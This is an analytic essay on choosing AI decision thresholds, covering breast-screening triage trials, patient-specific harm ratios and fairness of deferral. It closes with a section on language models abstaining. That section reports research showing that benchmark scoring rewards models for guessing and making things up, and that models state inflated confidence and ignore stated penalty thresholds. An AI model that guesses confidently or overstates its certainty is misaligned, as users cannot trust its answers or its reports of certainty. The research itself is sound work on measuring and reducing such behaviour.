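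The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, and reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Per 1,000 women, that is 7 more recalls, or about six extra false recalls for one extra cancer found. The AI strategy is therefore better at any harm ratio (the harm of a missed cancer relative to a false recall) above six, even before counting the saved work.

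The gain depended on the type of imaging. With ordinary mammography, the strategy found 1.6 more cancers and recalled 13 more women per 1,000, or about seven extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several X-rays, detection and recalls hardly changed, so the benefit was almost entirely the 65.5% reduction in work.

The overall price of six combines two changes that a programme could make separately. Not reading an exam can't find a cancer that reading it would have missed, so the extra cancers must come from AI support on the remaining exams. The German control group allows a rough separation. If unread exams in Córdoba resembled those that the German AI tagged normal, the changes per 1,000 women would be:

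| | Cancers found | False recalls | False recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reading low-risk exams | −0.15 | −7 | 45 |
| AI support on the rest | +1.15 | +13 | 11 |
| Both together | +1.0 | +6 | 6 |

At a harm ratio of 20, both changes are worthwhile. At a ratio of 100, the programme should keep the AI support but have radiologists read the low-risk exams too, unless their time is very scarce. Assessing only the combined trade-off would hide this difference, because the false recalls avoided on unread exams partly offset those that AI support adds.

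The separation uses numbers from another country and another company's software, so the 11 is only a rough estimate. The PRAIM results still suggest the same conclusion. When Eisemann and colleagues modelled leaving all normal-tagged exams unread, the gain in detection fell only slightly, from 17.6% to 16.7%, while the reduction in recalls grew from 2.5% to 15.0%.

### Comparing the prices with the running example

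The table shows the harm ratios at which each strategy beats double reading, for three values of radiologists' time.

| Strategy | Time costs nothing | 39 seconds per reading | c = 0.05 per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving German "normal" exams unread | Below 45 | Below 55 | Below 470 |
| Dutch system | Below 1 | Below 9 | Below 380 |
| Spanish strategy | Above 6 | Above 5 | Any |

With the running example's harm ratio of 20, the German and Spanish strategies are worthwhile in every column. The Dutch system is worthwhile only if a reading costs much more than 39 seconds of wages. It breaks even at about €3 per reading, or a minute and a half at €120 an hour. The German readings may have been quick because radiologists could see the normal tag. A programme with a shortage of radiologists should also value their time above their wages.

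Women in the older mammography survey accepted a ratio of 500. At that ratio, radiologists should read every exam that the German or Dutch AI would have decided, whichever column applies. The Spanish strategy would still beat ordinary double reading because it finds more cancers.

These figures are averages over all the exams that an AI decided, so they can show that a strategy is better than double reading but not that its threshold is the best one. To judge the threshold, a programme needs the number of cancers and false recalls among women just below it, as in the net-benefit comparison of Mirai's cut-offs.

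### More recent trial results

The largest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. The AI assigned each exam to one or two radiologists, so a radiologist still read every exam. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at the same specificity of 98.5%. Because screening with AI found more cancers at the same specificity and with less reading, it was better at any harm ratio.

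The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screen and the next scheduled one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI's design set a limit on one harm, an increase in interval cancers. Its researchers decided in advance to call the AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which corresponds to one additional interval cancer per 2,800 women. This margin gives some indication of how much harm they would tolerate in return for less reading. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just within the margin.

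At a radiology conference that ended on 3 December 2026, researchers presented an advisory AI that tells radiologists to rely on their own judgement when its prediction is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports average sensitivity of 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly. But about a third of the exams that unaided radiologists judged negative had cancer, so the test set contained far more cancer than a screening programme would, and the results can't be used to estimate benefits and harms per 1,000 women screened.

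England's new trial uses AI as a second reader alongside radiologists, according to BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader for NHS breast screening*. The trial may therefore provide little evidence about exams that no radiologist reads.

### Overdiagnosis makes B smaller

Some cancers that screening finds would never have caused symptoms or shortened the woman's life. Finding one is overdiagnosis, and treating it does harm without any benefit. The weights above are the same for every cancer found, so they overstate the value of the extra detections.

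In PRAIM, much of the gain in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some cases become invasive. Radiologists found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women when they used AI and 0.8 when they did not, a difference of 0.6 out of about one extra cancer found per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

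Let q be the share of cancers that are overdiagnosed, and T the harm of treating one of them, in units of one unneeded recall. The average benefit of finding a cancer is then:

(1 − q) × B − q × T

Suppose half of the extra DCIS in PRAIM was overdiagnosis, so q is 30% for the extra cancers. If T is 10, an invented figure that is probably too low for surgery and radiotherapy, the benefit falls from 20 to 11. The Spanish strategy as a whole is still worthwhile, at six false recalls per cancer, but AI support alone, at an estimated 11, only breaks even.

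Overdiagnosis also makes missed cancers less harmful on average, which favours leaving low-risk exams unread. The one missed cancer from the Dutch simulation that RSNA illustrates was DCIS. If the benefit of 11 applied to every cancer, the lower threshold in the original example would rise from 0.46% to 0.83%. But a hospital should not apply one value of q everywhere, because the extra cancers found with AI support may be more or less dangerous than those that triage misses.

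The analysis should also avoid subtracting overdiagnosis twice. An outcome model already accounts for overdiagnosis if it averages the benefit over every cancer found at screening, including those that needed no treatment. Survey answers about "a missed cancer" probably don't account for it, since most people will imagine a dangerous one.

Nobody yet knows q for the cancers that AI adds. Extra DCIS could also mean that radiologists are catching cancers before they become invasive, in which case fewer invasive cancers should appear later. In MASAI, there were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without, which is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to help separate earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis in PRAIM.

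## Setting thresholds for patients who differ

Overdiagnosis lowers the average benefit of finding a cancer, but individual patients differ widely in their chance of disease, in what treatment would do for them, and in how they value the outcomes. Only differences in benefit and in values should change the thresholds.

A woman whose mother and sister had breast cancer is more likely to have it herself. A good model includes this in her predicted risk, so a hospital that also lowered her thresholds would count her family history twice. If the model leaves out something important, the remedy is a better model. In a diabetes example from *Designing equitable algorithms*, ignoring race and ethnicity would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients without screening they could expect to benefit from, and would screen about 9% of white patients at an expected net loss. Applying the same correction to everyone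 may not fix this. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, a uniform recalibration improved calibration overall but widened the gaps between groups.

A woman with severe heart failure may gain little from finding a cancer early, however likely she is to have one. Values differ even between women of the same age and health. For example, one may dread a missed cancer, while another may dread more tests. A hospital can use medical records to estimate benefit, but it has to ask the patient about her values. Both benefit and values enter the formulas through B and H.

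With the same radiologist and a deferral cost of 0.05, the abstention zone is 1.8% to 57% for a woman with B = 5 and 0.18% to 12% for a woman with B = 50. The table shows which predictions the system would handle differently for the two values of B. The number of women at each prediction is invented.

| Predicted risk | Women per 10,000 | B = 5 | B = 20 | B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7,000 | Clear | Clear | Clear |
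| 0.3% | 1,500 | Clear | Clear | Defer |
| 1% | 1,000 | Clear | Defer | Defer |
| 5% | 450 | Defer | Defer | Defer |
| 20% | 40 | Defer | Defer | Recall |
| 40% | 10 | Defer | Recall | Recall |

These abstention zones depend on more than the harm ratio. A woman with B = 20 who minds an unneeded recall four times as much as most people also has a ratio of 5, and so the same treatment threshold of 16.7%. But her abstention zone starts at 0.97% instead of 1.8%, because the burden of a review is small compared with either error.

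### Strokes against bleeds

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause clots that lead to strokes. Anticoagulants such as warfarin prevent many of these strokes but cause bleeding. For *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001) interviewed 63 physicians and 61 patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation.

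The researchers first asked how many strokes warfarin would have to prevent among 100 patients over two years to be worth taking if it caused two extra severe bleeds. The average answer was 1.8 for patients and 2.5 for physicians. If warfarin prevented one stroke, 74% of patients would take it, but 38% of physicians would recommend it. The researchers then asked how many extra bleeds would be acceptable if warfarin prevented eight strokes. Patients accepted 17.4 on average and physicians 10.3. Answers varied almost as much among physicians (standard deviation 6.1) as among patients (7.1).

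Dividing the averages in the second question gives 2.2 bleeds per stroke for patients and 1.3 for physicians, while the first question gives only 1.1 and 0.8. The interview's design may explain much of the gap between the two questions. It used whole numbers of strokes, so nobody could express a ratio above 2 in the first question. The second question stopped at 22 bleeds, a limit that 57% of patients reached. The real spread is therefore probably wider than in these figures.

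Patients sometimes want less treatment than experts advise. *Preference-Based Antithrombotic Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues, 2005) reviewed eight studies with 890 patients. In six of them, fewer patients would take warfarin than guidelines recommended. Half preferred warfarin when the stroke rate on aspirin was 1%, and two-thirds did when it was 2%. Any single rule for patients at 1% would go against the wishes of half of them.

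Anticoagulants have improved since then. In *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Johner and Gencer (2026) put the point where treatment does more good than harm at a stroke risk of 1% to 2% a year, and note that newer drugs cause fewer bleeds in the brain. The old thresholds are out of date, but patients can still disagree about when treatment is worthwhile.

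In cancer screening, too, the public may give false positives either less or more weight than doctors do. Patients in the CT colonography experiment by Boone and colleagues tolerated far more false positives than professionals did. But in *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, the true-negative rate accounted for 32.8% of the weight in the public's choices and only 9.1% in physicians'. A hospital therefore can't adjust its doctors' thresholds to reflect patients' values without asking patients.

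### One threshold, several, or one for each patient

A hospital can estimate the loss from using a single pair of thresholds for all patients by measuring B in a sample of them. It then applies the single pair and each patient's own thresholds to the same set of predictions. The loss is the difference in expected harm between the two policies.

Suppose a third of the women in the table have B = 5, a third have B = 20 and a third have B = 50. The best single pair of thresholds uses the average B, which is 25, and defers predictions between 0.37% and 22%. For every prediction in the table, this leads to the same decision as B = 20. Suppose also that the women with B = 5 are all in the oldest age group, and that nothing in the records distinguishes the women with B = 20 from those with B = 50. The hospital could then use B = 5 for the oldest women and the average of 35 for the rest.

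| Policy | Loss per 10,000 women | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| One pair for all | 46 units | Estimate the average B |
| One pair per age group | 17 units | Estimate B and check calibration in each group |
| Each woman's own pair | None, before the cost of asking | Ask women how they weigh the errors |

Grouping by age recovers nearly two-thirds of the loss without asking patients any questions. It works this well only because age predicts B so well in this example. If the differences in B came mostly from patients' values, grouping by age would recover much less.

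At the same €1,200 per unneeded recall, 46 units come to about €5.50 per woman screened. The patient interviews by Devereaux and colleagues took 64 minutes on average, including consent and a test of mental function, so interviewing everyone would cost far more than it gained. But the hospital can wait for the prediction before deciding whom to ask. Women at 0.1% or 5% don't need to be asked, because their answers wouldn't change what the system does. Knowing B is worth about €230 for a woman at 20%, which could pay for a long conversation, but only about €20 for a woman at 0.3%.

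Some methods are quick enough to use with the second woman. In *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk*, a physician showed patients with atrial fibrillation a card numbered from 0 to 12 and asked how many major bleeds they would accept to prevent one major stroke. This question is cruder than an interview, but it may distinguish B = 5 from B = 50.

### When the patient's values decide

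So far, deferral has been worthwhile because a reviewer can find out more about the disease. Even when the chance of disease is clear, the right decision can depend on the patient.

Suppose a woman has had every useful scan, her chance of cancer is 5%, and the remaining choice is between a biopsy and waiting. If patients' treatment thresholds run from 2% to 10%, only some women at 5% should have the biopsy, however certain that 5% is. A range this wide is plausible. In the experiment by Boone and colleagues, the middle half of the patients gave answers that imply thresholds from 3.7% to 14% for bowel polyps.

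For simplicity, this example places half of the women at each end of the range, with harm ratios of 49 and 9. For a hundred women at 5% risk, performing a biopsy on everyone has an expected loss of 95 units, where a unit is now the harm of one unneeded biopsy. Performing none has an expected loss of 145. Asking each woman and following her answer reduces the loss to 70, so the conversation is worthwhile if it is less than a quarter as burdensome as an unneeded biopsy. At 1% or 20% risk, asking would not change the decision for anyone in this range.

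When a woman's probability of cancer is 5%, the formula from Nixon and colleagues gives a harm ratio of 19. The clinician then needs to find out only whether missing a cancer would be more or less than 19 times as bad for her as an unneeded biopsy, not her exact ratio.

A second radiologist would not help here, because the image doesn't show what the woman wants. A system that defers for this reason therefore has to pass the case to someone who will talk to her, and explain why it deferred. In the mammogram example, both kinds of deferral can happen in turn. The system sends a prediction of 5% to the radiologist for any B from 5 to 50, and someone then talks to the woman if her risk is still within the range where women disagree.

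Many cardiologists already work like this. In the survey *Current management of atrial fibrillation in routine practice*, 44% of physicians said that when the stroke risk is low enough to make anticoagulation debatable, they decide together with the patient. Another 32% said they recommend the drug directly.

### Must a clinician do the weighing?

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026 that treatment decisions must stay with clinicians. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and they see no "correct" answer to that. Real patients often differ from those in trials, so good care often departs from the guideline, and someone must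 answer for that. They think a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They also think this responsibility is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision.

One reply is that software can ask patients what they prefer. A tablet can show the question about bleeds and strokes as easily as a card can, and it will ask every patient in the same words. Doctors are not obviously a better source, because the physicians in the warfarin study had different values from the patients and from each other. A patient's treatment could therefore depend on which doctor she saw. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) also cites reports that language models outperform physicians in recommending treatment and managing chronic conditions, so AI may be good at more than diagnosis.

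The evidence that software can ask these questions is weaker. Boone and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals who answered online and those who answered face to face, but only 21 people answered online. All the patients had an interviewer because such questions are hard to understand, and three of the 75 still could not complete the task. About a third of the participants who at first refused any trade-off in the cancer questions changed their minds after seeing extra slides about the harms, so whoever writes the slides has some influence over the threshold.

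Software seems well suited to measuring how a patient weighs known outcomes. It is less likely to reveal that she can't travel to follow-up appointments, or that she mainly wants to be well enough for a wedding in June, unless someone included a question about it. A sensible approach would be for patients to answer the software's questions first, and for a clinician to then talk to those whose answers are inconsistent or close to the point where the decision changes.

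Parsons and Rodman's point about responsibility would hold even if elicitation were perfect, but it is much stronger for choosing a cancer treatment than for clearing a mammogram. With B = 20, having the radiologist read the images of 10,000 women at 0.1% would lose 626 units compared with clearing them. Accountability would have to be worth at least that much to justify those readings, and a screening programme can be held accountable for its thresholds without a clinician reasoning about every image.

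### Unequal deferral and unequal accuracy

A system that uses a single threshold can defer much more often for some groups than for others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) shows this for software that predicts how well students will answer questions. With one confidence cut-off for everyone, the software abstained on 15% to 18% of predictions for younger students and 22% to 29% for older ones, but the rates for boys and girls were nearly equal. In medicine, Riley and colleagues point out that risk estimates are less certain for patients who were poorly represented in the training data. A system that abstains when it is uncertain would make more of these patients wait for a reviewer.

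Abstention rates don't always differ between patient groups. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, GPT-5.4 refused to assess dental X-rays in 2.7% of 8,460 requests, and the rate didn't differ by the race or sex stated in the prompt. But the study varied only the description of the patient, so it can't show whether images from different groups would be equally easy to assess.

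Abstention can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models on five datasets and made them abstain on their least confident predictions. In a language task, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

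One of the datasets had 156,848 chest X-rays, which the model checked for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, and such models can learn to look for the tube. The model did worst on patients who had fluid but no tube or other device, and these patients may be undiagnosed. As the model abstained more, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy for these patients sometimes fell. They all had fluid, so a fall in accuracy means the model missed it in a larger share of those it still classified.

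Abstention can lower accuracy in a group the model serves badly, because it removes unconfident predictions and the errors in such a group are often confident. Suppose a model is right about 40 patients in a group and wrong about 60. If it abstains on its 40 least confident predictions, half of which were right, it keeps 20 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and accuracy falls from 40% to 33%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, more abstention lowers accuracy whenever the model starts out wrong more than half the time.

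Their partial remedy is to train the model to do as well as possible on the group where it performs worst. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, although a small gap remained on the X-rays. The method requires group labels during training. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) instead lets a system pass a case either to a clinician or to a model trained for a particular subgroup. On one test set, when about half of the cases went to these models, roughly three in ten of those went to the model for the wrong subgroup. The models still did adequately on these misdirected cases.

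When an AI that only advises abstains on some cases, people decide those cases without its help. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that this could be unlawful discrimination in the UK if some groups get less help. For consumer credit and reoffending, the cases they consider, they would rather show uncertain predictions with a warning, though they concede that this may not improve decisions. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians did worse when they saw wrong predictions, so hospitals should test such warnings before relying on them.

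### Equal thresholds or equal error rates?

Even a calibrated model with the same threshold for everyone will usually have different error rates in different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, not just on how the system treats people at the threshold. Suppose there is no reviewer, B is 20, and the system recalls every woman above 4.8%:

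| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a 1% risk | 900 | 700 |
| Women with a 10% risk | 100 | 300 |
| Cancers found | 10 of 19 (53%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Healthy women recalled | 90 of 981 (9%) | 270 of 963 (28%) |

The system treats women with the same risk alike, yet it misses nearly half of the cancers in Group 1 and a fifth of those in Group 2. Raising sensitivity in Group 1 to 81% would require recalling 540 women with a 1% risk. This would find about five more cancers but cause 535 unneeded recalls, a net loss of 427 units. Lowering sensitivity in Group 2 by clearing 105 women with a 10% risk would lose only about 115 units, but it would miss ten more cancers.

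The main argument for equal thresholds, which *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes in general terms, is that moving a group's threshold away from the one that serves its interests increases the total harm from errors. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) warns that equal error rates can mean "levelling down", where the better-served group loses and nobody gains. Thresholds should still differ where B and H differ, so this argument supports equal thresholds only for patients with equal stakes.

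Supporters of equal error rates can answer that if a woman in Group 1 has cancer, it is much more likely to be missed, and statistics about her group don't help her. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* judges models partly by gaps in error rates between groups. For most diseases it uses the share of cases missed, because a miss may do more harm than a false alarm.

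Unequal error rates can also reveal a fault that equal thresholds hide. If poor images made the model give every woman in Group 1 a risk of 1.9%, the model would still be calibrated for the group, but the system would clear them all and miss all 19 cancers. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a study that set one cut-off for all patients. For detecting fluid around the lung, sensitivity minus the false positive rate was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. This gap could come from different risks or from a model that works less well for Black patients, and a hospital should find out which.

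Unequal error rates between groups are a good reason to investigate, but equalizing them is a poor goal. Better information about the badly served group can reduce its errors without harming anyone else, which moving a threshold can't do. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues found in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022) that building fairness constraints into training typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold.

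Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose comparing groups by subgroup net benefit, which also reflects how much disease each group has to begin with:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents. A group where nobody has the disease scores 1. In one example, a model that includes ethnicity as a predictor is used to select people for a diabetes prevention programme. Compared with offering the programme to nobody, using the model raised the score for Asian people by 55 per 10,000 and for white people by 7, so both groups gained and the gap between them narrowed. Leaving ethnicity out of the model lowered the score for Asian people by 32 per 10,000. Giving the programme to a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but by harming both groups.

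Choices are harder when capacity is short. In the lung cancer example, the hospital can scan only 3% of people, and it can favour the most deprived fifth by giving them a lower threshold. Lowering that threshold as far as is efficient raises their score by 4.2 per 10,000 but lowers the whole population's score by 0.8. If the fifths are equal in size, everyone else together loses about two units for each unit the most deprived gain. The same trade-off arises when reviewers are short of time and a hospital has to choose whose cases to defer.

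## Setting thresholds for language models

The mammogram model gives one number, the chance of cancer, but a language model writes a reply, so the relevant probability is the chance that the reply is right. The reply can also be wrong in several ways. Suppose a patient with back pain asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take. If the chatbot wrongly calls it safe, the patient may get an upset stomach or, if they take blood thinners, a dangerous bleed. If it wrongly advises against ibuprofen, the patient has a sore back for a few more days.

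Because the errors differ so much in harm, confidence alone isn't enough to decide whether to answer. In this example, a right answer has a benefit of 1, and the chatbot is 90% sure that "yes, it's safe" is right. If every error would cause an upset stomach with a harm of 1, answering has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If one in ten of the errors would cause a bleed with a harm of 100, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.09 − 1 = −0.19, and the chatbot should not answer. Nobody can list every possible error in a written reply, so developers usually apply a single penalty to all wrong answers.

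### Scoring "I don't know"

Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that this scoring rewards models for making things up. Their later Nature paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

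They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and scoring each reply as follows:

- right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is above t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a model with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of zero. Exams have long penalised wrong answers, but it is new to give the model the penalty so that it can guess when a wrong answer would do no harm and abstain otherwise.

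The penalty t/(1 − t) is the same odds used to weight false positives in net benefit. If right answers replace true positives and wrong answers replace false positives, the average score is the net benefit of letting the model answer, compared with nobody answering. Only the typical values differ. In the mammogram example, an unneeded recall subtracts a twentieth of what finding a cancer adds, while at a t of 0.9 a wrong answer subtracts as much as nine right answers add.

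### What abstaining is worth

A score of zero for "I don't know" implies that abstaining has no downside and no benefit. In a clinic, abstaining usually means deferring, which has a downside but often leads to a right answer.

Let L be the penalty for a wrong answer, r the chance that the clinician is right, and c the deferral cost, all in units of one right answer. If the clinician's errors are as harmful as the AI's, the expected scores are:

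Answer: p − (1 − p) × L

Defer: r − (1 − r) × L − c

Answering is better when the first line is larger. Collecting the terms gives (p − r) × (1 + L) > −c, and so:

threshold for answering = r − c/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 9 and a deferral cost of 0.1, the last term is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.84 if the clinician is right 85% of the time and 0.94 if the clinician is right 95% of the time. The scoring rule gives 0.90 instead. This is the same calculation as Chow's rule with an imperfect reviewer, from the section on calculating the thresholds, except that a right answer now scores 10 points more than a wrong one, instead of 1 point more.

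The penalty L has little effect on the threshold when the AI can defer to a clinician, because the clinician's mistakes incur it too. If L rises from 9 to 99, the scoring rule's threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.99, but the threshold with the 85% clinician rises only from 0.84 to 0.849. If the AI is 95% sure and the penalty is 99, answering has an expected score of −4.0 and deferring to this clinician has one of −14.1. A hospital that required the AI to be 99% sure because the stakes are high would send this case to the clinician, who is less likely to be right.

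A penalty of 9 also gives deferring to the 85% clinician a score of −0.6, below the zero for "I don't know". Taken literally, these scores mean that the patient would be better off with no answer from anyone than with this clinician's. That could be true for an idle question about vitamins, but not for crushing chest pain. Abstaining should score zero only when leaving the question unanswered does no harm.

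### Do models obey a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues tested the large models Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in February 2026. The prompts stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the scoring rule also helped. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt included the rule and 0.05 when it didn't. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

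Models were more reliable when they answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models responded much less to the stakes. In its test, RiskEval, ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered questions from three benchmarks and stated their confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer, given in the prompt, ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. Abstention and stated confidence hardly changed across that range. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

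The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and abstained whenever the stated confidence was below L/(1 + L). These are results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They are averages over penalties of 10 and above, in points per question divided by 1 + L:

| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
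| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Wang and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it. That seems right, but every score in the last column is still negative, so always abstaining would have beaten the external threshold too. The models' stated confidence was too high. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence averaged 91% on questions it nearly always got wrong.

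The prompts may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The RiskEval prompt gave only the penalty, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 9 means answering only when its confidence is above 90%. The prompts in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) likewise listed points for right, wrong and refused answers. According to the summary in Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, models refused more as the penalty grew but fell short of the best policy. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

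Moon's own experiments show that a high abstention rate can mislead. At a stated threshold of 0.75, 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by only 0.8 percentage points, and in the wrong direction. A hospital might therefore mistake an effect of the prompt's wording for caution. In eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, abstention changed by between −0.6 and +4.8 points.

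Models seem to use some internal sense of confidence when they abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with high or low confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. But models are bad at comparing that confidence with a threshold they are given. Moon reports from the same study that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%. The questions had four options, so even a blind guess would be right 25% of the time, well above that threshold.

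The prompt may partly explain that result, because it described abstaining to GPT-4o as seeking advice from an "oracle". If the oracle is always right and consulting it has no downside, the fallback formula gives a threshold of 100%, so the model should always ask. A prompt that states a threshold and also describes the fallback can easily contain conflicting instructions.

The large models in these tests date from early 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since. Current models may well follow thresholds better, but a hospital should check this at more than one threshold on the model it plans to use.

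### The medical benchmark

Similar doubts arise with medical questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a benchmark of about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half from American medical licensing exams and half from AMBOSS, a study platform for doctors. Each question has four versions, with or without an option to abstain and with or without the fact that matters most for the answer. GPT-4.1-mini identified that fact and rewrote the question without it. The models tested ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.1.

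Removing the key fact affected the models' uncertainty, measured with conformal prediction, less than adding the option to abstain did. Ideally, removing it would make them much less sure. Larger models weren't consistently better at abstaining, and step-by-step reasoning barely helped. The Qwen models abstained slightly less with their "thinking" mode on.

Human annotators also checked a small sample of answers from the Qwen models. They judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of the 49 questions with the key fact missing. The models abstained on only five of those 38, or 13%, and on two of the other 11. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 6% to 27%.

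However, the prompts encouraged the models to answer by stating that one of the options was correct, asking for the model's "best effort", and not mentioning a penalty. A student given those instructions would also guess. The benchmark therefore measures whether models abstain without being told to, which matters because patients rarely state a threshold, but it doesn't measure how well models would follow a stated threshold.

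### Prompting, training or an outside threshold

The simplest way to make a language model abstain more often is to change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0.4 points. They also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7.

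GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% of questions about obscure facts to answering 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. That is a large improvement, but the error rate is still above the 30% maximum for a model that answered only when it had at least a 70% chance of being right. Ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56% did a little better, with 32% wrong. Averaged over three models, however, the prompt was better than this ranking at abstaining on the right questions. Simply inviting the models to say "I don't know" gave erratic results, with GPT-5 mini answering 29% of questions and Llama 3 8B answering 0.2%.

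Developers can build the penalty for a wrong answer into a model's training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that large models typically abstained less than 1% of the time despite severe warnings, and proposes training with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. Models trained with a higher λ made fewer errors. But training fixes each model's penalty, so a hospital that revised its estimate of the harm from a wrong answer would need a different model.

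One possible fix is to vary the threshold during training and state it in each prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a 4-billion-parameter model, but its refusal rate did not vary with the threshold. Moon trained another small model at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. Training at four thresholds made the model answer more questions at lower thresholds, as intended, but this behavior was fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

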